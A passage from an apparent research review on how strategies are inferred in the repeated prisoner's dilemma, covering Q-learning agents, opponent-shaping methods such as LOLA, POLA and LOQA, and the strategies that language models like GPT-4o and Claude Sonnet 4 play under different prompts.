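|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllD | 43.1 | 3.3 | 23.4 | 3.1 |
| AllC | 6.1 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 6.8 | 8.1 | 18.5 | 6.0 |
| Grim trigger | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 18.4 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 9.9 |
| Win-shift-lose-shift | 7.2 | 56.2 | 8.9 | 64.2 |
| Other | 18.4 | 6.5 | 17.5 | 9.7 |

People played differently. In the same four versions, SFEM assigned 83% to 95% of them to tit-for-tat, grim trigger or longer-memory variants of the two, and none to win-stay-lose-shift or win-shift-lose-shift.

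Two rows in the table combine rules that differ only off-path. AllD includes the agents mentioned earlier that have grim trigger's preferences but never cooperate. AllC includes agents that would defect after DD but didn't start there. Such an agent cooperates on its first move, which leads to CC or CD, and cooperates after both. It could reach DD only by making a mistake, but it would then keep defecting until its partner cooperated, which a true AllC agent would not do.

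The tit-for-tat row includes agents that would open with a defection, because the value tables have no row for an opening move.

### Cooperating only after mutual defection

Win-shift-lose-shift was the most common strategy when the payoff for mutual cooperation was 48 and the discount factor was at least 0.9. Kasberger and colleagues had not seen it documented in earlier experiments. It cooperates only after mutual defection, so its cooperation probabilities after CC, CD, DC and DD are (0, 0, 0, 1). The name is slightly misleading, because an agent that defects against a cooperator earns the highest payoff but then defects again instead of shifting.

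After cooperating, an agent with this rule defects whatever its partner did. After defecting, it cooperates only if its partner also defected. Two such agents alternate between both cooperating and both defecting, so each cooperates in half of all rounds. Their moves match in every round, but neither agent rewards cooperation. A partner that always cooperated would earn 12 points in every round after the first, whereas one that always defected would average 37.5.

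The rule is therefore never a best response to itself. But when mutual cooperation earns each agent 48 points, two agents using the rule average 36.5 points per round, and either could gain only 1 more per round by always defecting. The gain would be 5 points if mutual cooperation earned 40, and 9 if it earned 32.

The researchers explain how a pair can learn the rule:

1. Both agents come to prefer defection in every state, so they remain in DD. The value of defecting there falls towards the value of earning 25 points forever, which is 500 at a discount factor of 0.95.
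2. The value of cooperating in DD may still be higher, because the agents have not updated it recently. If both agents switch to cooperation at about the same time, each earns 48 points and the value of cooperating there rises.
3. Both agents still prefer to defect after CC, so they return to DD and the cycle begins again.

The cycle lasts only if cooperating in DD continues to look better than defecting there:

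48 + δ × Q(CC, D) > 50 + δ × Q(DC, D)

Here Q(CC, D) and Q(DC, D) are the estimated values of defecting after CC and after DC. Against a win-shift-lose-shift partner, the true values are equal because the next round is mutual defection in either case. Accurate estimates would therefore show that defecting in DD earns 2 points more.

However, the agent updates only one of these estimates regularly. It passes through CC in every cycle, so Q(CC, D) settles at about 724. It reaches DC only by defecting when its partner cooperates, which stops happening once exploration ends. Q(DC, D) may therefore still be close to 500, the value of permanent mutual defection. An estimate 2.1 points too low is enough to sustain the cycle. If the reward for mutual cooperation were 40, the estimate would have to be at least 10.5 points too low, which may help explain why the rule is much less common at that reward.

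These agents show that a cooperation rate is a poor measure of reciprocity. With a payoff of 48 and a discount factor of 0.95, agents cooperated in 60% of rounds, but only 16% of them had learned tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift, the two common strategies that respond to a partner's defection by withdrawing cooperation.

### Does SFEM recover the known strategies?

The value tables can also be used to test SFEM's estimates. Trained agents make no errors, so Kasberger and colleagues created variety by having each frozen pair play 50 rounds and forcing one agent to depart from its strategy in three of them. They applied SFEM to the other agent's moves, using a list of 25 candidate strategies that included win-shift-lose-shift.

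The estimates for win-stay-lose-shift and win-shift-lose-shift were within about half a percentage point of the true shares in every version. The largest mismatch occurred with a discount factor of 0.9 and a payoff of 32:

| Strategy | Read from the value tables | Estimated by SFEM |
|---|---|---|
| AllD | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Tit-for-tat, with either opening move | 5.3% | 13.6% |
| AllC | 1.7% | 3.2% |
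| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Win-shift-lose-shift | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Other | 24.2% | 1.9% |

The researchers describe the differences across all versions as few and minor. They count tit-for-tat with an opening defection as "other" in the SFEM results, but as tit-for-tat in the value-table results. Counting it as tit-for-tat in both, as above, makes the mismatch larger. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a payoff of 32, SFEM estimates tit-for-tat's share at 34%, twice the true share of 17%.

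SFEM's higher figure for AllD is partly defensible. Four of the sixteen memory-one rules defect after both DC and DD, so an agent using any of them never cooperates again once it has defected. The researchers count two of the four as AllD and the other two as "other". SFEM can't distinguish the four in this test because the researchers forced only the partner's moves, so the recorded agent never cooperated by mistake and never reached CD or CC.

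The excess for tit-for-tat is more misleading. One of the unnamed rules cooperates only after DC. If the match starts from mutual defection and the partner is forced to cooperate, the agent cooperates in the next round, as tit-for-tat would. The two rules differ only after CC, which may not occur. SFEM probably counted some of these agents as tit-for-tat players, although they would never sustain mutual cooperation.

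The accurate estimates for win-shift-lose-shift also depended on including that strategy in the list of candidates. To test a list based on human play, the researchers fitted the agents' moves using only the strategies with an estimated share of at least 5% among people in the same version of the game. A likelihood-ratio test rejected this list in nine of the twelve versions. In the other three, practically every agent always defected.

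How badly the human list fits is more informative than whether the test rejects it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a payoff of 32, the test rejected the human list even though both lists explained about 99% of moves. When agents never err, even a small omission from the list is statistically significant. But with a discount factor of 0.95 and a payoff of 48, the human list explained 65% of moves rather than 99%. An analyst who assumed that these agents played like people would have treated about a third of their moves as mistakes.

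### More exploration

The main results come from agents that tried each action in each state about 20 times through random exploration alone. Kasberger and colleagues also trained agents with about 1,000 random trials, and others that never stopped exploring, choosing at random at least 5% of the time. The table gives cooperation rates at a discount factor of 0.95.

| Players | Pays 32 | Pays 40 | Pays 48 |
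|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, about 20 random trials | 38% | 55% | 60% |
| Agents, about 1,000 random trials | 8% | 85% | 91% |
| Agents, at least 5% random choices | 0% | 74% | 92% |
| Agents with two rounds of memory, about 1,000 random trials | 8% | 97% | 100% |
| People | 52% | 83% | 88% |

More exploration raised cooperation where cooperating was already profitable and nearly eliminated it where cooperating was less profitable. With 1,000 random trials, agents cooperated slightly more than people did in the two versions of the game most favourable to cooperation. The effect also depended on the discount factor, and at a factor of 0.9 and a payoff of 40, the same increase in exploration cut cooperation from 39% to about 20%.

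Averaged over the four most favourable versions, win-stay-lose-shift became the most common strategy once agents had at least 100 random trials, while win-shift-lose-shift eventually declined. This fits the explanation of how agents learn win-shift-lose-shift, since exploration corrects the outdated estimate that sustains it. But win-shift-lose-shift did not disappear even when agents kept exploring 5% of the time.

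When mutual cooperation gave each player 32 points, the discount factor was 0.95 and agents had 1,000 random trials, 92% of them learned AllD. Win-stay-lose-shift is not an equilibrium with these payoffs, although Kasberger and colleagues say it is when reporting this result. If both players use it and one defects from mutual cooperation, the defector earns 50 points and then 25 before the pair returns to cooperation, for a total of 75 over two rounds instead of 64. Discounting makes the early gain even more attractive. To be an equilibrium, win-stay-lose-shift would need a discount factor of at least (50 − 32)/(32 − 25), or about 2.6, but a discount factor can't exceed 1. The minimum is 0.67 when mutual cooperation gives 40 points and 0.09 when it gives 48.

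The results therefore make more sense than the paper suggests. Agents that explored widely learned win-stay-lose-shift where it was an equilibrium and abandoned it where a partner could profit by defecting. Those that explored little sometimes kept cooperative rules that a better-informed learner would have dropped.

The starting values in the tables mattered less. The researchers tried five other ways of setting them, from the worst possible payoff in every round to the best. The main strategies stayed the same, although cooperation in the most favourable version ranged from 60% to 75%.

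### Longer memory and changing partners

With two or three rounds of memory, there are too many possible rules to classify by hand, so Kasberger and colleagues used SFEM. The most common strategies were AllD and variants of tit-for-tat and win-shift-lose-shift. In the most favourable version, 41% of agents with two rounds of memory played a form of win-shift-lose-shift that cooperates only after two mutual defections in a row. Two such agents playing each other cooperate in one round out of three. Another 26% played the original win-shift-lose-shift. Win-stay-lose-shift fell from 10% to below 1%, and grim trigger remained practically absent.

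These estimates are much less certain than the memory-one results. The agents followed fixed rules without error, yet SFEM's estimated error rate reached 15% with two rounds of memory and 17% with three. The 25 candidates therefore left out many of the rules the agents had learned. Win-shift-lose-shift variants were probably common, but the estimated shares may include many agents whose strategies only resembled a candidate.

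The absence of grim trigger also depended on how the researchers matched the agents. In the main experiment, two agents played one endless game with each other. People in laboratory experiments usually play a series of games with different partners. To bring the training closer to this, the researchers divided it into games of random length and added a table row for the opening move.

When the same two agents met in every game, cooperation rates were similar to the main results, and win-shift-lose-shift and win-stay-lose-shift still accounted for most of the cooperation. When ten agents changed partners after every game, cooperation fell below 10% unless the discount factor was 0.95 and the payoff from mutual cooperation was at least 40. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy.

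Both designs had repeated openings, so these alone don't explain the change. A more likely cause is that an agent learns win-shift-lose-shift only if its partner starts cooperating after DD at about the same time. In a group of ten, an agent that had started doing this would often meet others that hadn't. But training lasted longer in the larger groups because all ten agents had to settle, and the researchers note that this may account for some of the difference.

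Q-learning agents can thus learn different strategies even when the game and algorithm are the same. An analyst who infers that agents trained with strangers play grim trigger can't assume that agents trained in fixed pairs would play it too.

### Learning to influence an opponent's learning

Ordinary learning agents treat their opponent as part of the environment, even if the opponent is also learning. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed LOLA, a method that takes the opponent's learning into account. LOLA started a line of research on "opponent shaping".

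Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∇V₂

Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, η is its step size, and ∇V₂ is the direction of change in θ₂ that would raise the opponent's payoff fastest. That direction depends on how the first agent plays. For example, if the first agent punishes defection, the opponent earns more by learning to cooperate. LOLA includes this effect when it calculates how to change θ₁.

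"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" tested its algorithm, LOLA, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that paid −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Each agent had a memory-one policy with one parameter for each of the five situations it could face, so the parameters showed the learned strategy directly. In most of 50 training runs, the LOLA agents learned probabilities close to tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06 per round. Naive learners averaged −1.98, close to the payoff for constant mutual defection.

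The paper also reports that LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time when they calculated the learning steps exactly, and 66% when they estimated them from samples. It doesn't define these percentages, and they are probably not shares of training runs. Naive learners scored about 20% on the same measure even though they nearly always defected.

The score may be the share of the five situations in which both agents act as tit-for-tat prescribes, which would explain the 20%. Two AllD agents do so only after mutual defection, which is one situation in five. By this measure, two grim trigger agents would score 60%. With a score of 81%, many runs could then have matched tit-for-tat in most situations but not all, so the learned probabilities are better evidence than the percentages.

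Foerster and colleagues also trained recurrent networks in Coins, the grid game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour counts as defection. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, while naive learners took coins of either colour. This shows that the LOLA agents cooperated, but they were tested only with the partners they had trained with, and agents that avoided each other's coins unconditionally would have produced the same figure.

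### Does the result depend on how the policy is written?

Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that LOLA's success depended on how the agents represented their policies. The researchers rewrote the five-parameter policy so that raising the parameter for CD lowered the probability of cooperating in every other state. The agents could still express the same strategies, but LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat. It also often failed when a neural network produced the five probabilities.

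Their alternative, POLA, also anticipates the opponent's learning, but it penalises each update by how much it changes the agent's behaviour rather than its parameters. In theory, two policies that behave the same way should then learn the same thing however they are parameterised, though the practical version only approximates this. The table gives the average probabilities over 20 runs, with payoffs equivalent to those in the LOLA experiments.

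| Method | Form of policy | Opening | pCC | pCD | pDC | pDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | Five parameters | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Five parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Rewritten | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| POLA | Five parameters | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
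| POLA | Rewritten | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| POLA | Neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

LOLA learned an exact tit-for-tat with the original five parameters. With the rewritten policy, it almost always cooperated after CD but defected in every other situation, including the first move. Such an agent never reaches CD, so any record of its play would look like AllD.

The averages for neural networks are harder to interpret because they may combine different strategies. LOLA's probabilities of cooperating, 0.41 after CC and 0.35 after DC, could mean that just over a third of the agents learned tit-for-tat and the rest AllD, or that all of them cooperated some of the time. POLA's 0.45 after CD could come from agents that each forgive about half of all defections, or from a mixture of strict and forgiving agents.

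Zhao and colleagues also counted how many runs "found" tit-for-tat. A pair qualified if it earned more than 80% of the best joint reward and both agents cooperated less than 65% of the time after the other defected. They acknowledge that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. The rule excludes AllC, AllD and win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates after DD. But it doesn't test what an agent does after DC, so a pair of grim trigger agents would also qualify. The measure is better understood as a count of pairs that cooperate conditionally.

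### Testing recurrent agents against fixed partners

Researchers can't read a recurrent network's strategy from five numbers, so Zhao and colleagues tested recurrent agents, trained on games of 50 rounds, against a scripted partner that always defected. In these games, mutual defection paid 0 and a lone cooperator lost a third of a point. POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other but defected against the scripted partner, scoring close to 0. LOLA agents sometimes learned to reciprocate but often learned to defect unconditionally.

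In this test, an AllC agent would have lost a third of a point in every round, and a win-stay-lose-shift agent would have lost half as much on average. The POLA agents' scores rule out both, which self-play can't do. The scores don't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, since both defect against this partner from the second round on. The partner also defected from the start, so an agent that judged its partner only by the opening move could pass, and the test doesn't show how an agent would respond to a defection after a long period of cooperation.

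*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of partners. The method assumes that the opponent assigns a value to each action and chooses higher-valued actions more often. The agent can then influence the opponent by changing the rewards that follow the opponent's actions. If the agent defects after the opponent defects, the opponent's value for defecting falls, so it becomes less likely to defect again. Training is much faster because the method doesn't have to simulate the opponent's learning steps.

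In the prisoner's dilemma, the LOQA agent also had one parameter for each of the five situations. Its learned probabilities resembled tit-for-tat but were less extreme. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest this is partly because their model of the opponent never assigns an action a probability of exactly 0 or 1. They also cite their observation that once the agents cooperated in every round, further training made them less likely to retaliate. This decline would not show up in self-play scores.

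In Coins, the researchers tested ten trained LOQA agents against each other, agents trained by other methods, and partners that always cooperated or always defected. On a three-by-three grid, LOQA agents averaged about 0.3 points per step with each other, close to the 0.35 that two partners who always cooperated would earn. Against a partner that always defected, LOQA agents averaged −0.05 and POLA agents averaged −0.03. LOQA agents' scores with each other and against the defector are good evidence that they adjust their behaviour to their partner. As with POLA, however, the scores don't show which of the partner's actions cause the change or whether the agent would forgive a partner that stopped defecting.

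The researchers then enlarged the grid to up to seven by seven and required agents to score well both with each other and against the unconditional defector. All three LOQA runs met the strictest standard on grids up to six by six, and two met it on the seven-by-seven grid. No POLA run met it on any grid larger than three by three. But agents need more steps to reach a coin on a larger grid, so a low score could also reflect poor navigation. An agent may try to retaliate but collect coins too slowly to do so effectively.

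Some of the more recent claims of extortion discussed earlier are also based more directly on the trained strategy than others. Meulemans and colleagues examined their agents' cooperation probabilities, while the 2026 paper on in-context co-player inference relied on how two agents divided the rewards.

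## What do language models turn out to play?

A language model has no value table that a researcher can compare with an inferred strategy. Researchers have instead asked models for their next move, applied SFEM to long games, and trained classifiers to recognise strategies in short ones. These methods can produce different results for the same model. Most of the models studied date from 2023 to 2025, and developers have since replaced them.

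### Asking for the next move

The table gives the full results of Pal and colleagues' questions to five models, as the share of 50 answers that were cooperative. Forgiver defects only after CD, and generous tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat that sometimes cooperates after the other player defects.

| Model | Opening | pCC | pCD | pDC | pDD | Closest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Forgiver |
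| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Win-stay-lose-shift |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | Generous tit-for-tat |

The models differ mainly in what they do after their own defections. Some of the strategy names fit only loosely. Gemini's probability of cooperating after mutual defection is 0.42, which is closer to grim trigger's 0 than to win-stay-lose-shift's 1. In another experiment, the same paper calls a set of answers "grim" that has the same 0.42 probability after mutual defection.

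The researchers also told the models that they would play only one round. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 then defected all 50 times and Gemini defected 42 times, so their cooperation in the first experiment depended on the game being repeated. Llama cooperated all 50 times, which suggests that its cooperation in the first round of a repeated game has little to do with future rounds.

The intermediate rates should be treated with some caution, because Pal and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model except GPT-5. At that setting, a model should give its most likely answer every time. Llama cooperated 13 times out of 50 after CD, probably because the two options were almost tied and small differences in the computation decided between them. At a normal temperature, its rate could be quite different.

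### Are the inferred strategies equilibria?

A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no other strategy earns more against it than it earns against itself. For a memory-one strategy, checking the 32 deterministic memory-one strategies is enough. Pal and colleagues found that all five inferred strategies are equilibria in an infinitely long game. When the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama remain equilibria.

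Claude Sonnet 4's strategy has the weakness described earlier for win-stay-lose-shift. A partner that always defects earns 5 points and 1 point in turn, which averages the same 3 points as mutual cooperation, but it gets the 5 first. If the game has a probability w of ending after each round, the partner averages

(6 − w)/(2 − w)

points per round. That is 3.01 at w = 1%, so the strategy fails the test by a hundredth of a point. At w = 50% the average is 3.67, which gives the partner a strong reason to defect.

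The test also treats 50 cooperative answers out of 50 as a probability of exactly 1. A model that cooperated 97% of the time after CC would produce the same record about 22% of the time. Two grim trigger players cooperating at that rate would stop cooperating after about 17 rounds on average.

### How the prompt changes the strategy

Pal and colleagues also told the models the chance that the game would end after each round, varying it from 1% to 50%. Theory predicts less cooperation as games get shorter. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers whatever the chance. GPT-5 cooperated less as the chance rose, with its cooperation rate after DC falling from 86% to 18%.

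Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the first round less often as the ending probability rose, but the size of the change is unclear because the paper's raw counts and its table of inferred strategies disagree. At an ending probability of 50%, the first-round cooperation rate is 20% in the counts and 46% in the table. The discrepancy is more serious for GPT-4o. At an ending probability of 1%, its cooperation rate after both players defected is 34% in the counts, closer to grim trigger, and 82% in the table, closer to win-stay-lose-shift.

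Llama's play depended much more on whether the prompt mentioned an ending than on the probability it gave. In the original experiment, Llama cooperated 49 times out of 50 after DC. When the prompt mentioned a 1% chance of ending, it never cooperated after DC, and its answers matched grim trigger exactly. Its answers stayed almost the same at every higher probability. An analyst who compared only the four probabilities would wrongly conclude that Llama ignores information about the length of the game.

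Pal and colleagues also varied the payoffs. Mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points, a lone cooperator got nothing, and defecting gave x points more than cooperating, whatever the other player did. Claude Sonnet 4 chose Forgiver for every x from 0 to 9. A partner that always defects against Forgiver averages 5 + x points, so when x is above 5 it gets more than the 10 points it would get by cooperating. GPT-5 became less forgiving as x rose, and its cooperative answers after DD fell from 50 to 24. Llama's answers after CD showed no clear trend, with 13 cooperative answers at x = 2, 30 at x = 3 and 5 at x = 5.

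Other experiments added one short sentence to the original prompt. "Near" in the table marks an approximate match.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | AllD | AllD | AllD | Near AllD | Near AllD |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | AllD | Near AllD | Near AllD | Near win-stay-lose-shift | Grim trigger |
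| "Play like a pro." | Near win-stay-lose-shift | Near grim trigger | Near grim trigger | Near win-stay-lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | Near AllC | Near Forgiver | Near Forgiver | Near Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | AllC | AllC | AllC | AllC | Near Forgiver |

Claude Sonnet 4 went from Forgiver to AllD when it was told to maximise points, even though the original prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points and the payoffs hadn't changed. This is more troubling than models defecting when told to exploit their partner, which isn't surprising.

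This makes studies hard to compare, because some include a similar sentence as standard. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) reminded their models that a player's objective was to get as many points as possible in the long run. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) gave their models the goal of maximising their total score. Models in these studies could look less cooperative than those of Pal and colleagues for this reason alone.

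Newer models may be just as sensitive. Anwar and Georgalos estimated the mixture of strategies played by GPT-5.2 (2025), and their estimate also varied with whether the players could chat. The different histories of play that the model faced may explain much of this variation.

### What a single round leaves out

A prompt that mentions only the last round doesn't reveal whether a defection was the partner's first or its tenth. Pal and colleagues therefore repeated their questions with the last two rounds in the prompt. The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50 for some of these two-round prompts and for the one-round prompt.

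| Rounds shown in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| CC, then CD | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| CD, then CD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DC, then CD | 0 | 46 | 50 |
| DD | 50 | 50 | 28 |
| CD, then DD | 0 | 16 | 50 |
| DD, then DD | 50 | 31 | 50 |

GPT-5's response to CD depended on which player had defected first. If both players had been cooperating, it always retaliated. If it had defected against a cooperative partner in the round before, it nearly always accepted the partner's retaliation and cooperated. This difference did not appear at all with the one-round prompt.

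Claude Sonnet 4's two-round answers also remove Forgiver's weakness. Against a partner that always defects, Forgiver cooperates every other round. The two-round answers produce the sequence C, D, D, C, D, D, so the partner averages 2.33 points instead of 3.

Llama cooperated after CD anywhere from 0 to 50 times, depending on what happened in the round before that. When the prompt described CD as the outcome of the first round, it cooperated 3 times. So its rate of 13 out of 50 for the one-round prompt doesn't describe how it treats defections in general, and it isn't an average over real histories, as a rate calculated from play would be. A model that sees a game's full history has exactly one past round to consider only in round 2.

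No model ever defected in the ten-round games between models described earlier, so those games did not test the inferred strategies after CD, DC or DD. There were also too few games to test Gemini's inferred 18% chance of opening with a defection. Gemini made only six opening moves, counting both sides of its game against itself, and if the 18% estimate is right, it would cooperate on all six about 30% of the time.

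In a second set of games, the prompt gave the exact length as ten rounds. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, and the other four models never defected. Since no round followed, these defections give no evidence of how a partner would respond, but they do show that the other models missed an easy gain. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o always defected when asked about a single round, yet cooperated in the tenth round of ten, where defecting also earns more and has no later consequences. A scripted partner that defected once or twice in the middle of a game would have tested all five inferred strategies much better.

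### Does "grim trigger" describe play against random partners?

Fontana and colleagues tested Llama 2 (2023), Llama 3 (2024) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) in 100-round games against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability and otherwise defected. They repeated each match 100 times and used SFEM to score how closely each model's moves matched known strategies. These scores measure similarity and can't be read as shares of a population, because they don't have to add up to 1.

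Llama 3's play best matched grim trigger at every partner cooperation rate. Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's play also best matched grim trigger with less cooperative partners, but it best matched AllC when the partner cooperated more than about 60% of the time.

With some of these partners, the grim trigger label rests on very little evidence. If the partner cooperates half the time, it first defects in round 2 on average, so a grim trigger player cooperates in about 2 of the 100 rounds. AllD never cooperates, so the two strategies are expected to differ in only those 2 rounds. In half of all games, the partner defects in round 1 and the strategies differ only in their opening move. With a tremble of 10%, opening with cooperation makes grim trigger nine times as likely as AllD. But a model that always cooperated in round 1 and then defected regardless of what its partner did would get the same label.

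Cooperative partners provide better evidence. If the partner cooperates 90% of the time, grim trigger is expected to cooperate for about ten rounds. Llama 3 cooperated almost all the time with a partner that never defected, but in fewer than 30% of rounds with partners that sometimes did. Because the researchers set the partner's behaviour, this contrast shows that Llama 3 responded to defection, but not that it would never forgive a defection.

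Fontana and colleagues showed the models only the last ten rounds because Llama 2 behaved strangely when it saw the full history. Against a partner that always defected, it first learned to defect, then drifted back to cooperation and cooperated fully after round 50.

The prompt also included totals of each player's moves and points, but in the example that Fontana and colleagues print, these totals carry no information about older rounds. That prompt lists rounds 2 to 6, and its totals cover the moves and points from only those five rounds, omitting round 1.

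A model could still keep defecting for more than ten rounds after its partner defects if it took its own recent defections as a reason to continue, as the memory-one version of grim trigger does. A simpler possibility is that a model defects whenever its prompt shows a defection by its partner. Against a partner that cooperates 90% of the time, this rule would cooperate in about 38% of rounds. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30%, so it apparently also defected in some rounds when the prompt showed only cooperation by its partner.

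### Classifiers trained on simulated players

Another approach is to train a classifier on games in which the players' strategies are known. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) simulated players that used AllC, AllD, tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift, some with a 5% error rate. Their best classifier, a recurrent network, correctly identified about 94% of the error-prone players. They then applied it to ten-round games between language models and kept only the cases in which it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9.

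A 2026 paper by much the same team, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, reports an accuracy of 98.4%. It covers 1,800 games in five languages, played by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) and Mistral Large (2024). The 2025 paper also gives strategy percentages for GPT-4o and Mistral Large, but they differ considerably from the 2026 figures:

| Strategy | GPT-4o, 2025 paper | GPT-4o, 2026 paper | Mistral Large, 2025 paper | Mistral Large, 2026 paper |
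|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 26.4 | 23.7 | 26.1 | 33.7 |
| AllD | 10.2 | 31.7 | 19.7 | 25.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29.3 | 22.8 | 29.9 | 16.4 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 34.1 | 21.9 | 24.3 | 24.8 |

The size of the payoffs explains part of the gap for GPT-4o. The 2026 paper pools games whose payoffs were all multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. This scaling doesn't change which moves are better, yet GPT-4o's AllD share was about 49% with the smallest payoffs and 21% with the largest.

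The high accuracy figures apply only to simulated players that use one of the four strategies. They also depend on the partner. The 2026 paper's simulated players faced random partners, whose mix of cooperation and defection brings out the differences between strategies. Language models play each other, and their games can settle into constant cooperation or defection.

The paper's handling of this ambiguity distorts its results. Of 3,600 records of play, the classifier was confident about 2,914, and roughly a quarter of these fitted more than one strategy. The paper counts such a record once under each strategy it fits. If both players cooperate for ten rounds, for example, the record counts as AllC, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. If every game went this way, two-thirds of the labels would be conditional strategies, even though no player had ever faced a defection. The finding that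 conditional strategies account for nearly half of the results is therefore partly a product of the counting. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests imply 3,828 observations, so the tests also treat the 914 extra labels as separate records.

The strategy percentages exclude the other 686 records, 19% of the total. Some of these may come from models that follow a rule outside the list, but the confidence threshold won't reliably exclude such models, because the classifier has to divide its probability among the four listed strategies and can confidently choose the wrong one. Grim trigger, for example, isn't on the list. If a grim trigger player meets a partner that cooperates twice and then defects for the rest of the game, the player makes the same moves as tit-for-tat would, so the classifier would probably label it tit-for-tat. This may matter in practice, since GPT-4o's answers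 to Pal and colleagues matched grim trigger.

The prompts also gave half the players a cooperative personality and half a selfish one, and the researchers used all four pairings equally. The similar overall shares of AllC (29%) and AllD (26%) may therefore reflect these instructions more than any tendency of the models. The paper suggests that alignment training explains why AllC is slightly more common, but the design gives little support for this.

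Both papers also risk confusing the model by expressing payoffs as penalties, where lower numbers are better. Each player gets 6 if both choose option A and 2 if both choose option B. If they choose differently, the one that chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10. Option A is therefore defection. A model that treated the penalties as rewards would prefer B whatever its partner did, because 10 is more than 6 and 2 is more than 0. The classifier would label this model AllC, although its strategy was to exploit its partner.

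This mistake is easy to make. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku misread the penalties in some Vietnamese games, and their own description of the payoffs ranks the numbers as if they were rewards. The prompts in the 2026 paper state in every language that lower penalties are better, which should help. Researchers can also test comprehension directly, as Fontana and colleagues did by asking their models about the rules, past moves and current scores. The models answered most types of question with 80% to 100% accuracy.

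The 2025 paper's conclusions about language are unreliable because they contradict each other. The main text associates Arabic and Vietnamese prompts with the most unconditional defection (AllD), but according to the appendix, English prompts produced the most, and Vietnamese prompts produced the most unconditional cooperation. In the 2026 paper, AllD's share ranges only from 22% in English to 30% in Arabic.

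### Conditional rates from a tournament

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which language models played against each other and against scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and random play. Strategies that scored well became more common in later phases. For each model, the researchers calculated the four conditional cooperation rates from all its matches in a tournament.

In one study, Google's Gemini models retaliated more and took advantage of cooperative partners, while OpenAI's were more forgiving. In a tournament that also included Claude 3 Haiku (2024), Claude was the most forgiving of the three. It often resumed cooperating after a partner had exploited it and after it had defected itself.

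These rates are useful summaries of how the models played in the tournaments, but they aren't necessarily the models' strategies. The prompt showed up to 20 past moves, so a model could respond to much more than the last round. Pal and colleagues make the same point. The rates also combine play against very different partners. Many rounds after CD probably come from matches with partners that defect unprovoked, such as the random player, so a model's rate after CD may largely describe how it treats those partners. Since the mix of partners changed as weak strategies died out, a model's rates could differ between tournaments even if its strategy stayed the same.

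The clearest result concerns the chance that a match ends after each round. The table gives overall cooperation rates for two of the models.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | GPT-4o mini (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini almost stopped cooperating when another round was unlikely. Each tournament ran only once, but a drop this large is probably not due to chance. GPT-4o mini cooperated more often, but its strategy may not have changed. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, it lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so three-quarters of all moves are opening moves. A model that always opens with cooperation but sometimes retaliates later will therefore have a higher cooperation rate in shorter games.

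Short matches also make conditional rates much less reliable. Gemini cooperated in only 2.2% of rounds in that tournament, so it hardly ever reached CC or CD, and its rates for those two states are based on very few rounds.

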